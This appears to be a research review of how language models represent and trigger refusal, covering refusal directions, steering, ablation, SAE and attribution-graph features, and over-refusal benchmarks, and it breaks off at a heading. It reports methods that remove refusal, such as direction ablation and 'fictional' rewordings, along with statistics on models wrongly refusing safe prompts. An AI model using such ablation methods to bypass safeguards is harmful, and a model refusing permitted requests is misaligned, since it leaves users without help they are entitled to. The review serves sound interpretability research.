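The 11 sets of prompts mostly represent reasons for refusing rather than topics. The researchers sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every set covered many of them. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health in 10 each. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but change the reason for refusing. When they turned safety prompts into requests the model can't fulfil, steering with the resulting direction produced 26 out of 50 refusals that cited the model's nature or abilities, compared with 6 without steering. Two of the six types of rewriting had no measurable effect. So the directions depend at least partly on the reason for refusal, and comparing them only indirectly compares sex, drugs and violence.

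#### How similar are the directions?

On Gemma, the directions for two different categories typically had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

The four SorryBench directions were much more alike, with cosines from 0.73 to 0.92. They were also close to the safety direction from CoCoNot (0.81 to 0.89), so one benchmark's style does not fully explain the similarity. Safety directions were much less similar to some of the other directions. For example, the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13 with the WildGuardMix direction and −0.06 with the XSTest direction.

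One way to interpret these numbers is to suppose that each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that category, with all the parts at right angles. The cosine between two categories is then the shared part's fraction of the squared length. A cosine of 0.5 means that the shared and specific parts are equally large, while the cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and crime means that the shared part makes up 92% of the squared length.

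However, the directions' shared part may come from the benign prompts rather than from refusal. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts, so anything unusual about that pool, such as its style, would affect all ten. Two directions measured from the same baseline have a cosine of 0.5 even if the baseline and the two other groups of activations are unrelated and equally far apart. The typical cosines are therefore weak evidence for a common refusal signal. The higher cosines among harmful categories are better evidence, but cosines alone can't show that the model uses what those directions share.

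#### Steering towards refusal

The researchers then steered the models with each direction. They tested 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unsteered models refused half of each. With strong steering, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. Most directions had a similar effect on Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals of harmful prompts to only 65% on Llama and left them at 50% on Qwen.

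The directions had more influence on how the models refused. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all the refusals they classified cited its nature or limits as an AI. With the WildGuardMix direction, all of them cited safety or ethics.

This fits a shared final signal that different directions can activate. If a later layer responds to one direction r, adding any vector with some component along r will trigger refusal when the vector is strong enough. But the directions have nearly identical effects only at strengths where refusal is close to its maximum. At a moderate strength, the four CoCoNot directions without harmful content made Gemma refuse 38% to 40% of the benign prompts, while the other seven made it refuse 56% to 82%.

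#### Removing the directions

Removing directions gave less uniform results. In the main ablation table of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing a direction derived from a single category turned between 0% and 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, while removing one derived from all 11 categories turned 81% into answers. The researchers take this as evidence of a common core.

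The simple model of shared and private parts predicts such a gap. If the two parts are equally large, removing the direction for one category removes only half of the shared signal on requests from another category. Removing the average of all 11 directions removes the whole shared signal, because the average has almost no private part.

But the details in the paper's appendix make the headline comparison less clear. The main table describes the 81% direction as an even sample across categories. In the appendix, that figure belongs to the best of five samples chosen for clear-cut refusals, and the even samples do worse. The corresponding figure of 87% for Qwen matches a direction built only from WildGuardMix. The appendix gives these shares of refusals that turned into answers:

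| Direction built from | Gemma | Llama | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single category (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–40% | 1–92% |
| An even sample of all categories (average of five) | 46% | 38% | 35% |
| Clear-cut refusals from all categories (average of five) | 79% | 66% | 51% |
| A filtered sample from WildGuardMix | 76% | 61% | 87% |

On Gemma, a mixture still did much better than any single category, but on Qwen the XSTest direction did better than every mixture, at 92% in the appendix and 74% in the main table. So a direction from a single category can sometimes stop many kinds of refusals.

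The appendix also helps explain an apparent contradiction. The main text says that removing the safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals but leaves many others. On Gemma, 0% to 15% of refusals remained in the safety, SorryBench and XSTest sets, against 34% to 45% in the four sets without harmful content. But in the ablation table, removing the ordinary WildGuardMix direction flipped only 2% of Gemma's refusals, so the two results cannot come from the same direction. Judging by the numbers, the "safety direction" is probably the one from the filtered WildGuardMix sample, which flipped 96% of Gemma's content-policy refusals and 25% of its refusals of ill-posed requests, though the paper does not say so.

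Two samples of 32 harmful prompts from the same dataset reportedly gave directions that flipped 2% and 76% of refusals. If that result is right, the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the number of categories.

The low figures for single categories are also poor evidence for separate routes, because most of these directions seem ineffective at removing refusal in general, not just in other categories. On Gemma, the hate speech direction flipped only 0.6% of refusals across seven content-policy sets, one of which was hate speech itself. If it had captured a separate route for hate speech, it should at least have stopped the refusals in that category.

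#### Shared and specialised features

The researchers also used SAEs to break the activations into features. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten again raised refusals on both harmful and benign prompts.

They then compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each category. In the middle layer they examined, 893 features were in all 11 lists. The rest were particular to a few categories, such as requests for harassment or for artwork that a text model cannot produce. On this account, the directions differ because each combines the shared features with different specialised ones.

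The size of the core may be misleading. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), which used an SAE of the same size on this layer of Gemma, reports that about 91 features are active at a time. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many features that rarely or never fire on any of the prompts, and these could appear in all 11 lists without having anything to do with refusal. Some of the core features also seem to have several meanings. One was labeled as being about smear campaigns in the combined data, but about unsupported media in a set without harmful content. The steering result with ten features is better evidence that a small set matters, but each category had its own set of ten, so the result does not show that all categories depend on the same features.

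### Do newer models have the same bottleneck?

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. In models that reason first, refusal can also depend on the chain of thought, the text they write before the final answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering reversed refusal in only 39% of cases in one test on a reasoning model based on Llama 8B. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* (2025), a forum note, describes refusal as a subspace that is one-dimensional only in small models.

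*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) identifies three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. One captures harmfulness before the model deliberates, another whether the prompt and the chain of thought fit together, and the third is a standard refusal direction. The refusal direction best separated refused from answered requests, but it did not reliably control refusal.

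Newer evidence also supports a narrow channel. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined four open models at the last template token before the answer. Activations there varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at the words of the text in the three models with reported figures. In OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero and hardly affected the model's moral judgements.

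Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend mainly on a harm signal, whereas in Llama it draws on broader moral content. A channel of 9 to 15 dimensions is narrow but can carry several signals, so it supports the weaker claim that refused topics pass through a small number of directions rather than just one.

### Which explanations still fit?

Models probably don't use fully separate mechanisms to refuse sex, drugs, violence and other harmful topics. A single direction, averaged over many harmful subjects, strongly influences refusal in 13 models, and the directions for different harmful categories in Gemma overlap heavily. Unrelated mechanisms would be unlikely to produce both results.

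Separate routes are more plausible between harmful requests and other requests that a model declines. About 40% of Gemma's refusals of incomplete, unanswerable and similar requests remained after the safety direction was removed. The harmful-content and self-reference directions that Khindkar and Povarova studied also had largely separate effects, and their cosine was 0.25. But the hypothesis about sex, drugs and violence concerns harmful topics, so a separate route for incomplete questions would not be evidence for or against it.

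Refused topics do not all pass through a single direction, at least in the models in which Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions. Each category probably contributes a different mixture of features to a shared final signal, perhaps with a few weaker signals beside it. A sum of topic features, an OR of them, or a harmfulness feature that the model does not build from topics could still trigger refusal.

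The experiment on removing several independent directions doesn't show whether refusal depends on a sum or an OR. Removing each direction alone stopped some refusals, and removing more of them stopped more, as a sum would predict. Under an OR, removing one active input should do nothing while another remains active. But the results are averages over many requests, and some requests may have activated only one input and others only another. Removing each input would then stop a different group of refusals, even under an OR. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to know which signals were active on each request and remove them one at a time and together.

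## Are there topic features upstream that cause refusal?

Researchers have traced the refusal signal backwards through models and found features for particular topics and dangers that can cause refusal. The evidence comes from a few open models and one commercial model, and some of it is based on only a handful of prompts.

### Tracing refusal back to early layers

In a two-week project, later extended, Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for early features that raise or lower the refusal signal in Gemma-2-2b-it. As they describe in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, they worked in five steps:

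1. They ran the model on a prompt and measured the refusal signal at layer 15, here called R.
2. They computed the gradient of R with respect to the activations at layer 5. The gradient is a vector pointing in the direction in which a small change to an activation would raise R the most.
3. They took the dot product of this gradient with the direction of every feature in an SAE dictionary for layer 5.
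4. They added up the results over all the tokens in the prompt and ranked the features.
5. They steered with the top features, one at a time, to see whether the model would refuse.

The score in step 3 is

score of feature i = dᵢ · ∇R

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and ∇R is the gradient. A score of 0.5 means that adding a small amount of the feature should raise R by about half that amount.

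The researchers wrote three harmless prompts that they thought were close to the border of refusal. The model answered all three until they added a feature:

| Request | Some of the top features | What happened after steering with one of them |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination | With "sexual content", the model declined to write sexually explicit material |
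| How to test the effect of a new bacterium in a lab | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse | With "infectious disease", it declined because the pathogen might be dangerous |
| How to get a client to transfer payment | Scam, hiding, fake | With "scam", it declined to explain how to scam people |

The December 2023 comment predicted features of this kind, and adding one of them was enough to cause a refusal. On the hugging prompt, the top features also raised R more than randomly chosen features did.

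The match between the added feature and the model's stated reason suggests that the features matter, but their effect on refusal is stronger evidence. A reader of the post pointed out that a model may decide to refuse first and write a justification afterwards. Steering with the refusal direction also produced reasons that suited the request, such as consent for the hug and fraud for the payment.

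The ranking also included features with strongly negative scores. For the hugging prompt, these included features for social gestures, farewells and greetings, which are innocent interpretations of a hug. They look like negative terms in a sum, which would make refusal less likely. The researchers did not report steering with them, so their effect is only a prediction from the gradient.

The main limitation is that the score measures what would happen if a feature became stronger, whether or not it is active on the prompt. For example, the "sexual content" feature may be inactive when someone asks about hugging. Steering then shows that a sexual content signal can cause refusal, but not that it does so when a user asks for pornography. Lee, Breck and Arditi did not analyse prompts that the model already refuses, where they expected saturation to weaken the gradient.

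The work is also preliminary. The researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily. One of them told a reader that the three prompts were "very cherry-picked" and that prompts far from the border tend not to give interpretable features.

### Features for seven kinds of harm

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B using CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories. They kept the seven categories whose questions the models refused more than 80% of the time: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, and adult content. These cover sex and violence, but drugs have no category of their own.

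For each category, the researchers first took the ten features in each layer whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They then estimated each candidate's effect on the word "I", which usually opens a refusal, and kept the top 20. For these estimates they used attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each feature, for many features at once. Without the first step, the top features in Gemma were often about unrelated topics such as creativity or programming syntax.

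Each category's list had 20 features. Seven of these in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the lists for all seven categories. The researchers called these shared features common, and called the remaining 13 in each Gemma list and 10 in each Llama list specific.

They then suppressed one group while holding the other at its original values. Suppressing the common features made the models comply with harmful requests in every category. In each category, this worked better than suppressing the features specific to it. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone did very little.

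This is why Yeo and colleagues read features for subjects such as violence and drugs as indirect triggers. If a violence feature causes refusal only by activating the common features, suppressing it while they are held fixed should have no effect on refusal. If it also causes refusal in some other way, suppressing it should still have an effect. The result in Llama fits an indirect trigger, but it would also fit a feature that has nothing to do with refusal.

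To tell these apart, the researchers let the common features vary. They multiplied the activations of the specific features (now called harm features) by −3 and measured how far the activations of the common features (now called refusal features) fell at the end of the prompt. As a control, they did the same to 100 times as many random features.

| Average over seven categories | Gemma, harm features | Gemma, random features | Llama, harm features | Llama, random features |
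|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, as a share of their original activation | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Drop in the probability of "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The harm features therefore influence the refusal features. The positions where these features activate also fit this order, since harm features often respond to a particular word in the request, as a "risky behaviour" feature did to "overdosing", while the refusal features are most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt.

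#### How much does the suppression experiment show?

Multiplying a feature by −3 changes it four times as much as removing it. An activation of 2 becomes −6, a change of 8, whereas removal would change it by 2. If the refusal features responded in proportion, removing the harm features would lower them by about 0.12 in Gemma and 0.13 in Llama. The figures of 0.48 and 0.51 show that the harm features can influence refusal, but probably overstate how much of the refusal signal normally comes from those features.

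The control is also not well matched. Yeo and colleagues selected the harm features from those most similar to the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.19, against 0.23 for the refusal features. Reversing such a feature directly reduces the activation along the refusal direction, even if the model never uses the feature to decide whether to refuse. Reversing a random feature would not usually do this. A better control would use features that are equally close to the refusal direction but concern harmless subjects.

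The definition of "harm" is also weak, because it covers any feature that is not common to every category. A general refusal feature that made the top 20 in six categories but came 21st for adult content would count as a harm feature in those six. A general harmfulness feature that made all seven lists would count as a refusal feature. The split depends on how many categories the researchers used and where they cut off each list, so the experiment may partly show that less widely shared features influence more widely shared ones.

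The researchers found some features that were shared by several categories but not all. These often concerned broad ideas such as violence, legal terms or consequences. The researchers suggest that there may be a chain from harm to legality to consequences to refusal, but leave this to future work. Such intermediate features would complicate the hypothesis, because topics might combine in several stages instead of at a single trigger.

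The selected features explain less of the refusal for sex than for most other categories. When the researchers suppressed all 20 features at once, both models complied least with requests about adult content and child abuse. The researchers think this is because the requests were so extreme, but the search may also have missed features that matter for these topics.

#### When harm features stay active but refusal falls

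Yeo and colleagues also looked at requests that had been reworded to look innocent and that the models had complied with. They rewrote each one in plainly harmful language, kept the rewrites that the models refused, and compared activations on the two versions. On the disguised versions, the refusal features activated 73% less strongly in Gemma and 40% less strongly in Llama. The harm features activated 49% less strongly in Gemma but only 10% less strongly in Llama.

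In Llama, the refusal signal fell a good deal while the harm features hardly changed. This is hard to explain if refusal depends only on the strength of these harm features. The disguise may activate something that suppresses refusal, like an "unless" term in a rule, or it may remove a signal that was not among the selected features.

### From particular dangers to a general "harmful request"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They used these features to draw attribution graphs, which show which features influence which others on a given prompt.

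The main example was a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will write one for either substance alone, but it refuses to write one for both because mixing them produces a toxic gas. In the graph, the words in the request activate features for the dangers of mixing these chemicals. Those features activate others for a harmful request from a human, which lead to features for refusing and finally to the word "I".

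The researchers tested the graph by pushing groups of features to negative values in the original model:

- When they suppressed the features for the dangers of mixing, the refusal features weakened and the model wrote the advertisement, though it later added a warning.
- When they suppressed the harmful-request features, the model no longer refused at once, but it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement.

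The model's representation of a specific danger therefore forms before its general representation of the request as harmful, and can remain when the general one is gone.

This example also shows how tests that combine two topics can be misread. The model refuses bleach with ammonia but neither one alone, and this seems to be because the mixture is dangerous. The graph contains features for that danger, and suppressing them restored compliance even though the researchers had not suppressed the features for "bleach" and "ammonia". That would make this closer to an AND than to two topic signals adding up in the refusal trigger, although a sum of two weak signals would produce the same pattern of refusals.

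#### Many harms feeding one feature

Lindsey and colleagues also used the transcoder to estimate how strongly features generally influence each other across prompts. Tracing these connections back from a harmful-request feature, they found features for particular harms, such as assassination, criminals and blackmail. They also drew graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features formed loose groups by meaning, which the researchers took as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier.

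The researchers describe two kinds of features. Some respond to particular dangerous concepts, mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first stage of training. These feed into others that respond to many kinds of harmful requests, usually in a conversation between a human and an assistant. They suggest that the model learns about separate categories of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines them into general harmful-request features that trigger refusal.

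This is the closest published match to the comment's hypothesis, though here the specific features feed a general judgement about the request, which then triggers refusal. It also fits the shared core of SAE features that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reported in Gemma.

The evidence for how training produces this arrangement is weaker. For example, dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. But a dictionary learns features from the text it is trained on, and assistant refusals are rare in ordinary text, so such a dictionary could miss refusal features even if the model had them.

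OLMo-3 provides a more direct test, because its developers released checkpoints from different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction in the finished chat model and a corresponding direction in the model before fine-tuning. The cosine between them was only 0.155, compared with 0.070 for the upper end of a matched random range, and it barely changed over 13 late pretraining checkpoints. The model's representation of moral content, however, had already formed by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning only rotated it. Fine-tuning therefore appears to create most of the refusal direction, while relevant concepts are already present. Reblitz-Richardson did not trace connections from individual topics, so the results support Lindsey and colleagues' account of when refusal forms more than their account of how topic features connect to it.

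#### Is the word "bomb" enough?

A direct question about how to make a bomb gave a graph with more steps. Features for "bomb" combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activated features for dangerous weapon requests, then for harmful requests, then for refusal. In this case the weapons topic alone doesn't seem to trigger refusal, since the act of making a bomb also matters.

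In *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes from the same team, Chen and Lindsey (2025) found a different pattern when the user spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to make one. Claude refused, but its graph had no features specific to making a bomb. The "bomb" features connected almost directly to the harmful-request features, which looks much more like a topic triggering refusal by itself.

But one of the "bomb" features that promoted several harmful-request features was more active on "How do I detect a bomb?", which Claude answered, than on the request it refused. A threshold on this feature alone therefore can't explain why Claude refused one and answered the other. When the researchers asked how to detect a "B O M B", Claude refused again and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. They speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks from training, but found no direct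 evidence for this.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their attribution graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They checked several steps by intervening in the real model, which makes the bleach example fairly convincing as a single case, but the example doesn't show how often Claude refuses this way.

### Do topics outside the sample reach the same signal?

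If different topics converge on one refusal signal, a refusal direction computed without examples of a topic should still control refusals on that topic. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk and Refusal*, using posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts. They computed refusal directions from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm.

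The directions still predicted which posts two models would refuse to engage with. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused post projects further along the direction than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Across three sets of posts, it was 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Removing the direction also reduced refusals. In samples chosen to contain many refusals, explicit refusals by Phi-4-mini fell from 20–31% to less than 1%, and all kinds of refusal by Llama, including deflections, fell from 30–39% to less than 1%. Removing a random direction changed little. Even without the original direction, 10–19% of Phi-4-mini's responses still failed to engage in some way, so its softer refusals may depend partly on something else.

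This is good evidence for convergence because the researchers built the direction without examples on this topic. The posts were also mostly expressions of distress rather than requests for dangerous help. Goel and colleagues note that their results don't establish whether the models interpreted the posts as harmful requests. Their exploratory graphs of 20 responses from three smaller models differed between models. In Gemma, distress concepts led to hedging, while in Qwen, suicide-risk concepts led to crisis resources. Even if several models share a final refusal signal, the concepts that trigger it may differ.

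*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measured how much of an upstream circuit's effect passes through the refusal direction. The researchers selected 3,000 of about 261,000 candidate connections leading to the refusal direction at layer 15. Ablating these connections lowered the average refusal score on 64 harmful prompts from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15 raised the score to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

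The researchers chose the connections for their effect on that projection, which partly explains this result. But ablation cut refusals from 94% of the prompts to 20%, so these connections account for most of the model's refusals on this set. The researchers say the result does not mean that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

### Why convergence does not settle between a sum and an OR

None of these studies reports adding two topic features together and comparing the result with the effect of each alone. Without that comparison, their findings could fit either a sum or an OR.

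A gradient-based estimate adds up small effects, whatever rule the model uses. Suppose that sexual content has a strength of 0.2 and domination 0.3, and that the model clips their sum at 1. The total is 0.5, and raising either feature by 0.1 raises the total by 0.1, as in a plain sum. The two rules differ only once the total reaches 1, where the gradient of the clipped sum drops to zero. Lee, Breck and Arditi chose prompts that the model answers, so they probably stayed below any such limit.

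R stopped rising when they made a feature very strong, peaking at a steering strength of about 10 to 30, roughly the natural maximum of the top features. This could mean that the refusal signal saturates, or that stronger steering pushes the activations so far from their normal range that later layers no longer process them properly. The test varied one feature at a time, so it can't show whether a second topic would have added anything.

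The suppression experiment with Gemma and Llama has a different problem. Suppose two harm features, A and B, each have a strength of 1, and refusal activity cannot fall below zero, as is usual for SAE features.

| Intervention | Plain sum | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply A by −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply A and B by −3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A distinguishes adding from ORing. Multiplying A by −3 hides the difference, because B can no longer compensate. Yeo and colleagues used negative values and suppressed whole groups of features together, so their results would look much the same under either rule.

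They combined two influences in one test, though both lower refusal. They added phrases such as "fictional" to the end of harmful requests and measured the effect of also suppressing the harm features. In an example from Gemma, adding the word greatly lowered the refusal features, and suppressing the harm features then lowered them much less than it did without the word. This looks like an interaction, but there may have been little refusal activity left to remove. On average, the full phrases alone lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma. Even if refusal was near its minimum here, that wouldn't show whether it reaches a maximum when several topics are present.

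Attribution graphs don't settle this either. Lindsey and colleagues report that many specific harm features give positive input to general ones, which fits both a sum and an OR, since an OR made from neurons also begins by adding its inputs. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that MLPs write more net refusal evidence than attention does in all 18 chat models tested, mostly in late layers, but an MLP can implement either rule.

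### What the feature dictionaries miss

All the feature studies rely on dictionaries that reproduce a model's activations imperfectly. In attribution graphs, "error nodes" hold whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and they can't be interpreted. When Chen and Lindsey traced the refusal of "B O M B" backwards from the early harmful-request features, they mostly found error nodes, so they could not identify the refusal's ultimate cause. A test of whether topics add up would have the same problem, because part of each topic's contribution could lie outside the dictionary.

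Yeo and colleagues may also have left out important features, because they considered only those that already pointed somewhat towards the refusal direction. A drugs feature at a right angle to that direction could still activate refusal through a later MLP, but their search would probably miss it. This may be a serious gap in testing the hypothesis, because there is no obvious reason why a feature that only tracks the subject of a text would point towards refusal.

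A dictionary may also divide one topic among several features. The hugging prompt produced separate features for sexual content and sexual violence. If steering with both raised R more than steering with either alone, that could be because their directions overlap, so using both is in effect steering more strongly in the same direction. A fair test of whether topics add up would need to use features for clearly different topics and check how similar their directions are.

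Language models usually write the labels for these features after reading the texts that activate them most, and the labels can be wrong. One feature had an automatic label about protests and law enforcement, but Lee, Breck and Arditi renamed it "death" after looking at the examples themselves. Chen and Lindsey found that a feature that seemed to be about making bombs was more active on the username "bombayrocks" than on "How to make a bomb". Yeo and colleagues show a Llama feature labelled as being about violence and the consequences of conflict among the refusal features, although their appendix says that the figures mix refusal and harm features. They recommend establishing that a feature affects refusal before interpreting its label.

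Their dictionaries were also limited because they came from base models, which have been through pretraining but not refusal training. To see whether this mattered, the researchers trained the Gemma dictionaries for five middle layers further on chat data. The original dictionary reproduced the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, which leaves about 26% of the direction's squared length unaccounted for. The retrained one reached 0.98, which leaves 4%. Topic features are probably less affected than refusal features, since sex, drugs and violence all occur in ordinary text. Base-model dictionaries may therefore be better at finding the inputs to refusal than at showing where those inputs combine.

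A dictionary trained on a chat model still has some of these problems. Khindkar and Povarova used one for Gemma-2-9B and ablated the 250 features in layer 20 most associated with harmful requests. The model then refused 55% of harmful prompts, down from 100%, but it still refused every question about its own instructions. Ablating 250 features at layer 9 barely changed how far the model complied with harmful prompts. The layer 9 features may have been the wrong ones, or other features may have carried the same information. The test used at most 20 prompts per category. It also put drugs and weapons in the same harmful category, so it could not show whether each topic has its own features upstream of refusal.

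## Is the trigger the topic itself, or a judgement that the request is harmful?

Chat models routinely answer questions about sex, drugs and violence. They explain how contraception works, how morphine relieves pain and how the Second World War began. If an OR over topics triggered refusal, a model would refuse all of these questions. This is the main objection to the simplest form of the hypothesis. The alternative is that a model refuses when it represents a request as harmful, and that the topic matters only as a clue to harm.

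Raising the thresholds doesn't remove the objection, because a harmless question can be just as much about drugs as a harmful one. For example, "What is LSD?" is harmless but entirely about drugs.

### Safe questions that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models wrongly refuse safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. It contains 250 of these safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts made with small edits. For example, one edit changes killing a Python process (a running program) to killing a person.

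In some types of prompt, an alarming word appears but the topic doesn't, as in a question about buying a can of coke. In others, the topic is present but the user wants nothing harmful. The table shows how often two models from 2023 fully refused prompts of five types. Each type has 25 prompts, so 4% is one prompt.

| Type of safe prompt | Example | Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | Llama 2 70B without it | GPT-4 |
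|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | Buying a can of coke | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Figurative language | Making one's wife explode with laughter | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Safe contexts | Building a weapon in Minecraft | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| Definitions | What is LSD? | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Historical events | What happened on the Trail of Tears? | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| All ten types | | 38% | 14% | 6.4% |

A sensitive topic was far from enough to make Llama 2 refuse. Without the system prompt, it fully refused one of the definitions and one of the historical questions. If the topic alone triggered refusal, it should have refused nearly all of them.

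But sensitive words clearly had some effect. Llama 2 answered the question about coke as if the user wanted illegal drugs. It usually recognised that a prompt was about a game or sport, but often refused anyway. When asked about killing someone in the game Call of Duty, for example, it declined to explain how to harm anyone "whether in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues attribute such mistakes to "lexical overfitting", meaning models are too sensitive to certain words or phrases.

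Removing the system prompt reduced full refusals for every type of safe prompt, even though the questions stayed the same. We would expect this if the system prompt had lowered the threshold for refusal, so that a weak signal from an alarming word was enough to trigger one.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varied harm and alarming words separately in prompts to small open models. It found that refusal depended mainly on harm, although alarming words also caused some refusals of harmless prompts.

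### Over-refusal in current models

Newer models make this mistake much less often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists XSTest scores for six models as of November 2025, ranging from 0.95 for DeepSeek's R1 to 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 1. A high score could mean only that a model seldom refuses anything. Grok-4, for example, scored 0.97 on XSTest but only 0.40 on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. GPT-5 scored 0.97 on XSTest and 0.98 on HarmBench, so it can evidently tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

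Refusal rates on Anthropic's own tests are lower still. Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of benign requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.41% and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.71%, according to *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the newer Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

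The same summary suggests that topics still matter when a request really is harmful. Mythos Preview gave a harmless response to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Requests about illegal and controlled substances accounted for almost the whole gap. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of them, and Opus 4.6 on less than 5%. A harmfulness signal that ignored the topic could not easily produce this pattern. Mythos Preview may give drugs too little weight when it assesses harm.

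#### Same task, different danger

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison in biology, with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same task and differ only in the target protein. The first target is an ordinary human protein, the second comes from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. If biology as a topic triggered refusal, a model would refuse all three about equally often.

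The 19 models in the test refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best, with a Youden's J of 0.787. Youden's J is the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of false alarms, so a trigger that responded only to the topic of biology would score about zero.

Grok's score fits a judgement of harm, but it also fits a narrower topic feature for toxins and dangerous pathogens. Narrower topics are generally harder to tell apart from harms. A feature for "toxins" can produce much the same results as a harmfulness feature in this test, though it would also activate on a harmless question about how doctors treat food poisoning. Definitions and historical questions about a dangerous subject are therefore a stronger test than comparisons between a dangerous subject and a safe one.

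Models from later in 2026 seldom refuse ordinary laboratory work. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, eight of nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused none of 1,490 requests. The ninth, Gemini 3.6 Flash, refused 7.1%.

When a commercial model refuses, the refusal may not come from the model itself. Of the strict refusals that Weidener and colleagues got from Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same reason code, and they think the cause is how users access the models, not the models' weights. Anthropic also says that separate classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign requests. Such refusals are not evidence about features inside the model, so evidence about the mechanism has to come mostly from open models.

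### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

When Llama 2 refuses to define LSD, it may have misclassified the question as harmful, or the topic may have triggered refusal without that error. Behaviour alone can't show which happened. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the difference inside chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

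They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens that close the user's turn. They had noticed that a model may stop refusing a request when they delete those template tokens, which suggested that the model partly computes refusal there.

At each position, they located two clusters of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions that it answered and harmless ones that it refused.

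| Mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to harmful instructions | Closer to answered instructions |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to harmless instructions | Closer to refused instructions |

At the end of the instruction, activations tend to group by whether the request is harmful, but by the end of the prompt they tend to group by whether the model is about to refuse.

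The bottom row is evidence against the idea that refusal always follows from a judgement of harm. If that idea were right, the harmless instructions that a model refuses should be represented as harmful at the end of the instruction, but most aren't. An alarming word or topic might be adding to the refusal signal directly. Alternatively, the model may misjudge the request only later, at the template tokens, or distance to a cluster may be too coarse a measure of harmfulness. Still, the result appears to give the original hypothesis some support, at least as an explanation of over-refusal.

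#### The reply-inversion test

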